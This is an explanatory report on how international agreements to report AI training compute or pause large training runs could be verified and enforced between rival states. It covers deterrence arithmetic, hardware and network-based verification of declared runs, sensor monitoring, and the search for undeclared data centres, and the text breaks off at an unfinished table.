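# Enforcing international agreements to report AI compute or pause AI training

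## What has to be enforced, and why no outside judge can be assumed

Developers train the largest AI systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and the amount of computing used is one of the few things about a system that outsiders can hope to measure. Researchers have therefore proposed international agreements under which states would tell one another how much computing power they use, keep it under a ceiling, or pause the largest projects. No such agreement between rival states is in force. The United States and China agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI safety, but the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about intent, access and verification could easily disrupt them.

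An agreement is easier to write than to enforce. Enforcement is anything that prevents a violation or leaves the violator worse off. It normally depends on someone who can rule on the facts and impose a penalty, and two rivals may not agree on anyone they would allow to do that.

### Compute, and why chips are easier to count than ideas

Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running an AI system. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that make it up, so that it becomes more capable. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals.

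People often confuse FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, which can do 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 A100s a year, and longer in practice because chips in a big run spend part of their time waiting for data. Newer chips are several times faster, so analysts compare mixed fleets by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their speed.

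A compute threshold is the amount above which an agreement or a law requires a report, an approval or a halt. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds only as a first filter, since compute is a crude proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so more capable models fall below a fixed threshold over time. Heim and Koessler would exclude the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, because as of 2024 it usually took about 1 percent as much compute, while a recital of the EU Act includes it. If a treaty excluded fine-tuning, a state could do extra computing at that stage without it counting toward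 the threshold.

Even so, compute is a better target for enforcement than the alternatives. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and human talent on how easily each can be detected, denied to someone, measured, and controlled in supply. It rates only compute high on all four. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs a building and cooling to match. A chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML builds. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm, and the US government's attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm failed. Citation counts are a poor guide to what researchers can build, and civil liberties rightly limit how closely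 a state may watch them.

Counting chips does not reveal what they compute, though. Sastry and colleagues point out that a data centre visible from orbit may run any mixture of programs, that others may be underground or inside ordinary industrial sites, and that developers may learn to spread one training run over many places. The possibility of distributed training is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret buildings. Inference is even harder to monitor. Running one copy of a trained model takes so little hardware that nobody could expect to find every copy, so most proposals concentrate on training.

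### Three promises

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, each have their own AI developers, chips and data centres. They first promise to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP before it starts. Some time later they promise to pause such runs. Neither takes the other's word for anything. (Companies can make similar promises to one another, with different weaknesses.)

The first of these is a promise to report. Large runs stay permitted, and a state violates the agreement only by failing to report one or by giving false figures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a version in which developers notify their government or an international body before a large run, and cloud companies check for that notice before granting access to computing power. This looks workable within a single country, but in the example, B's cloud companies answer to B, so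 A learns only as much as B wants it to.

A promise to stay below a limit goes further, because it forbids some runs. A and B might agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 FLOP. A state could then cheat by declaring one large run as several small ones, or by reporting its chips correctly but understating how long they ran. The agreement could instead limit hardware, by capping the operations per second of any one cluster. That is easier to inspect, but it doesn't limit how long the cluster runs.

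A pause obliges both states to stop, on an agreed day, training runs that were lawful the day before, and not to resume them for a set period or until some condition holds. Inference and smaller training jobs carry on, so the data centres stay powered, staffed and full of chips. The most important quantity is then the breakout time, which is how long a party needs, once it starts to violate, to reach the capability that the agreement was meant to prevent. The economist Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* that breakout time shrinks even during a pause that everyone observes, because both sides go on installing hardware. In his illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year of full compliance, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

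Discovering a violation late also matters more for a promise to pause training than for a promise to report compute. B can declare a forgotten run in March instead of January with little harm. But if B trains a model during a pause, nobody can untrain it, and its parameters are a file that is very easy to copy.

### Courts and inspectors

Within a single state, disputes of this kind go to a regulator and ultimately to a court. The court can enforce its ruling without the loser's consent. It can order a company to produce its records, fine it, and send officers to collect the fine if the company refuses to pay.

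The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction through a general declaration, a special agreement or a treaty. Northeastern University School of Law's *International Court of Justice* counts 73 states, out of 193 UN members, that had made the general declaration by November 2021. If state A wins a case against state B, Article 94 of the United Nations Charter obliges B to comply. If B does not, A may turn to the Security Council, which may act "if it deems necessary". The Council has never done so to enforce a judgment, and Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, think it most likely never will. If A and B are the United States and China, each holds a veto in the Council. The Court also usually takes years to decide a contested case, while the breakout times in Gan's scenario are measured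 in months.

The usual substitute for a court is an inspectorate modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such a body would solve the problem if it were a trusted intermediary, meaning that all parties believed its findings about compliance and let it apply penalties. States rarely grant either kind of trust, and they can grant one without the other. State A might accept an agency's count of state B's chips but reject its opinion of what the chips computed. State B might accept both and still refuse to let the agency punish anyone. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, notes that under the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties the court of last resort is again the Security Council, and that governments sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence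 than to act on it.

Inspecting AI poses a further problem, because an inspector who sees enough to judge a training run may also learn how to copy it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this a trade-off between transparency and security, and considers checks built into the hardware especially attractive where the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust. It also reports that experts disagree about whether such checks between states are possible, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the most detailed draft treaty, also assumes that the parties do not trust each other, and makes verification a key part of the text for that reason.

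### Three ways to do without a judge

Verification means gathering evidence that lets one party, A, judge for itself whether another, B, has kept its promise, so nobody has to issue a ruling. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, ask how to turn a broad goal into concrete claims that someone can check. "B has paused" is too broad to check, but "These 40,000 chips did nothing but inference in June" might be specific enough. The evidence can come from human auditors, records that are hard to falsify, the hardware itself or employees who speak up.

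In a self-executing arrangement, a rule fixed in advance triggers a block or a penalty when some condition holds, without anyone making a new decision. For example, a chip might stop working unless both states keep renewing its permission, or B might forfeit a deposit once a specified proof arrives. (American lawyers use "self-executing" to mean a treaty that courts apply without further legislation. A treaty can be self-executing in either sense without being so in the other.) These arrangements still require trust in whoever designed the mechanism and in the evidence that triggers it.

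Legal enforceability means that a breach gives someone a legal remedy. A regulator can fine a developer under national law, or one company can sue another for breach of contract. Between states, the remedy may be a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that international law lets an injured state take to make a violator comply. If state B hides a training run that it agreed to report, state A might suspend a trade obligation it owes B. Countermeasures are attractive because A does not need a court's approval first, but this also means A decides for itself whether B broke the agreement.

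Technical writing on AI agreements tends to take the first approach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an agreement into its rules, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and the technical mechanisms, but covers only the mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart also set enforcement aside. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves open what A does after finding a possible violation.

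### When cheating pays

A small calculation with invented numbers helps to illustrate how the approaches differ. It follows the tradition of inspection games, which *Applications of inspection games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines as models in which an inspector tries to deter violations, or failing that to detect them as soon as possible, while the other side may have reasons to cheat. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) applies these models to treaties.

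Let G be what B gains from a violation that nobody detects, and p the chance that A detects it in time to deny B that gain. Let q be the chance that, after such a detection, somebody actually applies the penalty, and L the size of that penalty to B. B then collects G with probability 1 − p and suffers L with probability p × q. Cheating does not pay when

(1 − p)G < p × q × L.

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, the left side is 0.2G and the right side is 0.4L, so L must exceed 0.5G. If p drops to 0.5 and q stays at 0.5, L must exceed 2G. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty, as a multiple of G, for a few more cases.

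| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| p = 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Detection matters twice in this formula, because it both denies the cheater its gain and makes a penalty possible. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the necessary penalty to a quarter, whereas doubling q only halves it. But Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. In the 1961 essay that Roberts revisits, he added that a cheater can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even" if the injured side merely restores the military position that would have existed without the treaty. L is then zero, so cheating pays at any p below 1.

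Gan's model gives some reason to think that this is too bleak. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each state, an unanswered breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If a violator is caught, its rival restarts and the race resumes, with no further penalty. The violator then loses 1.5, against a possible gain of 0.7 from cheating. The rival prefers racing to standing still, so q is effectively 1. On those figures, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a violation. The payoffs are Gan's own choices, and he says that no evidence guides the main ones. The disagreement with Iklé comes down to whether B would see the end of the agreement as a loss, which a state that signed only to slow its rival down would not.

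Of the three approaches, verification raises p. Self-executing arrangements mainly raise q, pushing it towards 1 by removing the decision about whether to respond. An arrangement that switches chips off also directly denies the violator the gain. Legal enforceability raises L through fines and sanctions. It also raises q, because allies are more likely to join a response that is clearly lawful.

The formula assumes that timely detection is enough to deny B the gain, but in most cases A would also have to act. If B keeps its gain whenever A fails to respond, the condition becomes (1 − pq)G < pqL, and the first example needs a penalty of 1.5G instead of 0.5G. The formula also ignores false alarms. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes games in which an inspector can both accuse a party that obeyed and miss one that did not. With 100 declared runs a year and a 2 percent chance of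 a false alarm on each, A would wrongly accuse B at least once in about 87 years out of 100. People can resolve such a mistake by talking, but an automatic penalty would be imposed anyway. Repeated dealings, which the formula also omits, strengthen deterrence, because a state that expects to need further agreements stands to lose more than any single penalty if it is caught.

The most awkward omission is that some governments may come to see G as unlimited, because they believe that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful system wins everything, permanently. No finite L will deter them unless p is 1. Even in Gan's example, a state that cheats under the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence succeeds 68 percent of the time. Penalties are close to useless against a government that sees G as unlimited, so A has to rely on finding the training run in time to stop it, or on making it physically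 impossible to start.

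## Checking a declared training run inside a rival's data centre

Suppose state B keeps the first promise and declares a run. It tells state A that one of its developers will train a model at a named site, on 50,000 H100s, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, so if the chips average 40 percent of that, the run will last a little under four months. (The figures are invented.) A wants to know whether the run matched B's declaration and whether the chips were used for anything else during that time.

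Inspectors can count racks, compare serial numbers and trace cables. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable today, though they take a lot of labour and leave gaps in coverage between visits. But a chip looks the same whatever it computes, so the inspecting side also needs records of the computing itself, which the rival keeps.

### From the chip to the cable

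Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the scheme that the later designs are based on. A model's training data, their order, the training settings and the random seed almost completely determine its parameters at any point in the run, so the parameters work as a fingerprint of the run's history. Firmware on each chip would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's worked example, and store a hash of the parameters it held in memory at that moment. A hash is a short string that a standard formula derives from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash.

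B would keep a transcript of the run, consisting of its settings, its data in order, and periodic copies of the whole model, called checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and B would have to produce a transcript that leads to every hash they found. The sample can be small when the run is large. With a threshold of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP and a rival that owns 100,000 H100s, inspecting 60 chips a year gives a 90 percent chance of catching a run of twice the threshold within 30 days. If the run could be anywhere among ten million chips, inspectors would have to check about 6,000 a year. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP worldwide, with faster chips, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors would be needed, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

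All of this depends on the firmware. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its built-in protections, and two rival states would each suspect the manufacturer as well. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats on-chip features as only one of six approaches. Two others use separate devices: network taps, which copy data as it passes between machines, and analog sensors, which measure things like power draw. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage. These need no new hardware, and a cheating state would have to keep many people quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. But a state could use a smaller, carefully vetted group for a violation, and automation may shrink that group further.

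The six approaches are supposed to back one another up. If taps would miss a violation 30 percent of the time and interviews 60 percent, both would miss it only 18 percent of the time, provided their failures are independent. They may not be, because a government that can corrupt the taps can probably also decide whom A gets to interview.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in an Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They doubt that anyone will soon design new on-chip mechanisms that rivals accept, but think devices outside the chip would be quicker to develop, perhaps taking months. Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful, but also warn that a determined state could probably circumvent the technical approaches until much more research is done.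 The two reports are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage is an author of both.

Cankaya (2026) gives the most specific plan for doing this with devices outside the chip in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, and invites readers to find mistakes in it. The plan fits existing data centres and separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. It would check B's declared run as follows.

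### Committing to the records

Before training starts, B sends A hashes of the settings, the random seed and the ordered training data, but keeps the files themselves. If A later asks for one of the files, B must provide a file that matches the hash, under controlled conditions. Shavit would also require every run to start from parameters that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. Otherwise B could report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last one ended.

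At this step both sides need to trust only the mathematics of the hash. A commitment by itself shows only that B hasn't altered a record since sending the hash, but B may have lied when it wrote the record.

So A also wants evidence that was not written by B. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway through which all traffic between the cluster and the outside world must pass. It would normally sit just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming messages. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, sends the same light down two paths, and a device on one of them hashes the traffic. A receives only the hashes. A second splitter gives B a copy of everything A receives, so B can recompute the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirm that nothing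 else is leaving the building. The gateway also scrambles timing and rewrites spare fields in the traffic where B might hide a message, using random numbers that the two sides generate jointly.

A relies on its own hashing device, B relies on its own monitor, and both rely on glass that they can inspect under a microscope. The design's main attraction is that A and B don't have to trust the same chip. Nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals would both trust and, according to Cankaya's overview, got no further than extremely simple chips.

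Both sides also have to trust the guards and the walls, because the hashes are much less useful if even one cable or radio link bypasses the gateway. Cankaya aims to keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second and thinks that zero is unrealistic. At one kilobit per second, it would take about 250 years to send out a one-terabyte model but well under a minute to send out a page of text. This limit therefore works better for enforcing a rule against secretly training large models than one against secretly using them.

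A more serious limitation for B's run is that a gateway at the edge of the site can monitor data going in and finished models coming out, but not the updates that chips exchange with one another. Cankaya and colleagues say that it blocks the removal of results from undeclared work but does not directly prevent the work. To monitor training itself, A would need taps on the internal network, which carries far more data, and engineers at Amodo Design are still testing whether passive splitters can handle those speeds. The best-specified design is therefore built for inference, although A and B have made promises about training. In the discussion under the overview, a reply evidently by Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

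### Choosing what to check

A doesn't need to check the whole run. Divide it into segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. If a fraction f of the segments is false and A checks s of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^s.

Each segment A draws is honest with probability 1 − f, and B escapes detection only if all s segments drawn are honest. If f is 1 percent and s is 300, A catches B about 95 percent of the time.

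| Segments checked | Chance of catching 1% false | Chance of catching 0.1% false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95% |

Sampling is appealing because the size of the run doesn't appear in the formula, but size does affect how much computation the checks require. If B's run has 1,000 segments, checking 300 of them means repeating 30 percent of the run. If it has 100,000 segments, the same 300 checks repeat only 0.3 percent, which would occupy 600 H100s for about a month. But B would then have to store 100,000 checkpoints, which at five terabytes each would take up half an exabyte.

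A must choose after B has committed, and B must be unable to predict the choice. The formula also holds only if a check always detects a false segment. If checks detect false segments only half the time, the effective f is halved, and 300 checks catch 1 percent falsification 78 percent of the time rather than 95 percent.

Some frauds need very few false segments. Baker and colleagues discuss joining records of different runs and presenting them as one run, in which case the only false segment is at the join. If one segment in 100,000 is false, A's 300 checks have a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. Tests that take little compute, such as looking for an abrupt jump in the parameters, can be run on every segment and are a better defence here than sampling.

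Most importantly, f is a share of the segments that B recorded. A cannot sample work that B never recorded, so it will not find that work however many segments it checks.

### Recomputing a segment

A now sends its list of segments over a one-way link. B supplies the files, and the machines confirm that the files match the hashes. They then load the checkpoint from the start of a segment, repeat the training on the recorded data, and compare the result with the checkpoint from the end.

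B will not let A see the files, and A will not accept B's word for the result, so the recomputation needs a facility that both have inspected. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Baker and colleagues describe a cluster in which A supplies and operates the computers while B controls everything that leaves the room. Cankaya's overview places the facility inside B's site, cut off from all networks, with three small clusters, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Nothing leaves unless all three agree, and the output is little more than a pass or a list of suspicious hashes. With this layout B does not have to send its secrets off-site, even in encrypted form, but every additional site is another place where they might leak.

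A might still distrust the fast AI chips inside its own cluster, particularly if B made them. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer give those chips the inputs but withhold the claimed answer, because a rigged chip can't easily fake a match to an answer it hasn't received.

Recomputing a training segment may not reproduce the recorded parameters exactly, because AI chips round their results and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits. These differences grow over many steps. Shavit adapts a verification procedure from Jia and colleagues (2021) that accepts a segment if the recomputed parameters fall within a small distance ε of the recorded ones. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for honest noise, which gives a forger some room to falsify the record. Later researchers found ways to fool the original procedure. In 2023, Choi and colleagues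 proposed further requirements, such as a random order of training data and a check that each checkpoint has partly memorised the most recent training data. These requirements stop the known attacks in limited experiments, but nobody has proved that they stop all attacks.

Exact repetition appears to be possible for inference. Cankaya reports exactly reproducing the arithmetic of a model with four billion parameters by recording details such as the type of hardware and how many requests the chips processed together. A commenter on the draft conceded this but objected that for training, every library, compiler and custom program would have to behave predictably, and any update could break that. The burden would also fall on honest developers, who would then want to work on unmonitored machines. Nobody has tested exact repetition of training at the scale of B's run, so the objection still stands.

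### Proof instead of repetition

In principle, B could avoid the shared facility by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation on committed data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. B would keep its files, A would check the proof on its own computers, and neither side would have to trust the other's hardware.

Proving a computation currently takes far longer than running it. Cankaya's overview cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass takes about 5 × 10^13 operations, which an A100 at top speed could do in less than a fifth of a second. The proof therefore takes over 4,000 times as long as the pass would at that speed.

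Even this overhead is tolerable for inference, because only a sample of requests needs to be proved. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips devoted to proofs could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If no proof failed that day, this would show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.028 percent of the requests were false. Training is much harder to prove. If one update of such a model uses four million tokens, an A100 working at zkLLM's rate would need 18 days to prove that the tokens had passed through the model, and would still have to prove how the parameters then changed. An agreement would also cover far larger models than this one.

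Recomputation takes about as much computation as the original run if A has suitable chips. If A insists on emulating B's chips in software, the overhead is about 10,000-fold, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed, which is no better than that of a zero-knowledge proof. Zero-knowledge systems also calculate with whole numbers, so they prove only a close approximation of the computation unless they reproduce the chip's rounding too. In 2023, Shavit considered cryptographic methods unworkable for the largest training runs. Cankaya keeps them as a backup in case they mature, and the overview gives overheads only for inference. Recomputation is the only one of the two methods that states could soon attempt for B's run.

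### Looking for work that nobody recorded

A proof or a recomputation can show that B's records are true without showing that they are complete. To test completeness, A can compare the computing B's chips could have done with the computing B has declared, but the uncertainty is large. If B says its chips averaged 40 percent of top speed and they really averaged 45, they did an extra 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP over the four months, more than the European Union's threshold for a model of systemic risk. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend measurement from outside the chip mainly where a modest amount of undeclared work would be tolerable.

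Sensors might narrow the gap by detecting when a chip does undeclared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran inference and trained a model with 168 million parameters. A statistical model fitted only to recordings of permitted work then flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In continuous use it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

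This is a good result for one chip, but B has 50,000. If each of them produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, A would receive about 5,700 an hour, far more than any verification agency could investigate. That rate is uncertain, because a single alarm is a poor basis for estimating it. A could also wait until many neighbouring chips raised alarms together.

The other weak point is the reference recording, from which the monitor learns what permitted work looks like. A makes the recording on B's hardware, so B can try to contaminate it. When training made up about 5 percent of one part of the recording, the monitor no longer detected one form of hidden training at all, and it raised no extra alarms on permitted work. A can test the monitor on a known example of training, but in Kimpson's tests this check exposed a different kind of silent failure and missed this one.

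Two other tests from 2026, summarised by Kimpson, taught a classifier from examples of both training and inference. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 percent accuracy using a chip's electrical current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent using the chip's own readings across nine types of hardware. Against one disguise the classifiers had not learned, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent in the first study and to 43 percent in the second. Adding another test raised detection in the first study to at least 98 percent.

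These are laboratory experiments, and the rest of the chain is less advanced. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, but Cankaya's overview treats a first prototype of the complete system as yet to be built. It lists no working three-cluster facility and no purpose-built chip for cleaning traffic at the gateway. The closest thing to a field test is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, all of whom wanted it to work, ran confidential safety evaluations using security features on existing chips. None of these projects has taken a large training run from commitment to recomputation against an operator who was trying to cheat, so nobody has measured what the whole process would cost. Cankaya's target is less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than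 1 percent.

### When training looks like inference

The sensor tests rely on the fact that ordinary training keeps updating the model's parameters while inference never does, but this difference is becoming less useful. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete update.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. Writing the attempts is inference. Developers can give that work to separate chips, which receive new parameters from time to time and otherwise behave much like chips that serve customers. Suppose 40,000 of B's chips write attempts and 10,000 carry out the updates. B could truthfully claim that those 40,000 chips did nothing but inference in June, so four-fifths of the chips in a large training run would pass the check.

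A pause that permits inference has the same loophole. B could generate and grade attempts during the pause, then train on them once it ends. The attempts would become somewhat less useful as the model changed, but B would still have done much of the compute-heavy work during the pause.

Training and service differ in these cases by where the output goes, which a current probe can't detect. Taps might help if they could match each output to a customer or to a later training run. The agreement would also have to count inference toward the threshold whenever its output feeds training, and someone would have to decide how to treat answers that a company sells to customers and later trains on.

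Recomputation becomes harder too. B can't follow Shavit's suggestion of committing to its training data in advance, because the model hasn't written the data yet. B also can't put the data in a random order beforehand, which removes one of the better defences against forged transcripts. B could instead commit to one batch of attempts at a time, sending a hash of each batch before the update that uses it. A would then have to recompute samples of the attempts, the grading and the updates. If the grader was a person or a live website, A can't recompute the grading and has to trust a log of it.

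### False alarms, leaks and compromised devices

The sampling formula also gives A's chance of a false alarm. Suppose that an honest segment fails to reproduce one time in a thousand, because of a software fault or a flipped bit. A will then get at least one failure in 26 percent of honest runs if it makes 300 checks, and in 95 percent if it makes 3,000.

A failed check doesn't show whether the cause was error or malice. Cankaya's overview calls for a procedure, agreed in advance, in which B discloses more and more until the parties can tell which it was, but leaves the procedure for others to design. One commenter on the draft thinks this is the scheme's weakest point, because a cheater could stay within the normal rate of errors and wait for A to get used to dismissing them. That seems right, so A has to measure the honest error rate on real machines before anyone relies on the system.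 Otherwise, B could hide cheating among the errors with little risk of being caught.

B has more to fear from leaks. The evaluation facility is the only place where computers under A's control handle B's models and data, and leaking even a few bits there may matter. A machine rigged to leak data could signal one bit by causing a disagreement, so Cankaya would set a limit on faults and investigate any excess. A series of individually harmless questions about the training data could also together reveal B's methods, which is a reason to settle the questions beforehand.

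Either side may have tampered with the equipment. Each can practise attacks at home on copies of it, and will use only the ones that work reliably. Baker and colleagues suggest dismantling a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions. The three clusters protect the parties only if they do not share a vulnerability. They therefore need different suppliers and software, but must still produce identical answers.

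### Getting inspectors through the door

A treaty binds the state, but a company usually owns the data centre. If A and B are the United States and China, American law shows how much domestic preparation inspections would require. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that government safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business whose owner refuses them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it treated trade secrets as property, so a government that forces a company to reveal them may owe compensation. Hashes and pass-or-fail results reduce that risk but don't remove it, because a leak could make a secret permanently worthless to its owner.

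Under the US Export Administration Regulations, letting a foreign national inspect equipment in a way that reveals controlled technology can count as an export, even if nothing leaves the building. A Chinese inspector who opened a server in Texas might need an American licence, and so might an American team that shipped advanced chips to China for the recomputation. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and lawyers could dispute whether an inspectorate counts as one. Storing the evidence may also conflict with privacy laws, which often require companies to delete personal data they no longer need. B has to keep the original traffic for every hash, including whatever customers typed, for as long as A may ask for it.

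The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires officials to seek the owner's consent to an inspection and, if the owner refuses, to apply for a warrant. Without a similar law for data centres, an owner who refused could delay an inspection that both governments had promised to allow.

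## Finding data centres that were never declared

The checks on B's declared run cover only the chips that A knows about. If B keeps another 10,000 H100s in a building it never mentioned, A has no hashes from them and no sensors on them, and B can use them to break the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe three problems that any agreement based on hardware has to solve. Inspectors have to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, make sure that newly made chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether a solution to each problem still works as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, and they conclude that the search for hidden chips fails first.

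They reason that the other two tasks concern chips already on record, and each has a crude last resort. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored site is computing, they can cut its power. If governments lose track of new chips, they can halt production, because only a handful of factories matter. These remedies depend little on the size of the violation, but searching gets harder as sites get smaller, because small sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out.

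But the last resorts work only if somebody can order them. B's own officials would have to cut the power in B. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They rank the three problems by technical difficulty, but all three may be hard to solve between rivals.

### Chips with owners but no address

Koopmanschap and Barten start from a public count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The other 3.36 million belonged to smaller known companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

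Even when A knows who owns a chip, it may not know where the chip is. Epoch AI had earlier found the buildings that housed just 15 percent of the total, in a project that looked only for large sites. Its *Methodology* puts coverage at 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. But Epoch's staff find many sites through company announcements, local news and the air-quality permits that American operators need for diesel generators, and a government hiding a data centre would publish none of these.

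### What gives a building away

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and its cooling equipment usually sits outdoors. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, needs an array of cooling towers or large chillers, even though the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. An array like that looks odd beside a small building, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling units for 1,000 H100-equivalents resemble those on a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

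The main evidence that satellites can find the larger sites comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample therefore doesn't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the classifier starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

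Some larger sites may also escape detection. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation. Amazon's standard building has no obvious cooling equipment outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building. Amazon wasn't trying to hide anything, but if a state were, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI.

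Electricity records are a partly independent check. A data centre draws a high, flat load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have counted 137. A would also need B's utilities to hand over their records, and B could keep a site out of those records by generating power there. Internet traffic reveals little, because the chips in an ordinary training run exchange most of their data inside the building. Seismic sensors can pick up the compressors of an underground site, but only if someone already suspects the site and puts a sensor near it.

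Records and human sources may be more useful than instruments for finding undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest asking suppliers of specialised data-centre parts who bought them, and investigating implausible explanations, such as an AI company's claim that it used a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulations.

### What a hidden site could train

At about 10^15 operations per second each and 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s do 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP then takes

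10^24 / (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds,

or about three days. The table gives the time for other runs and other sites.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
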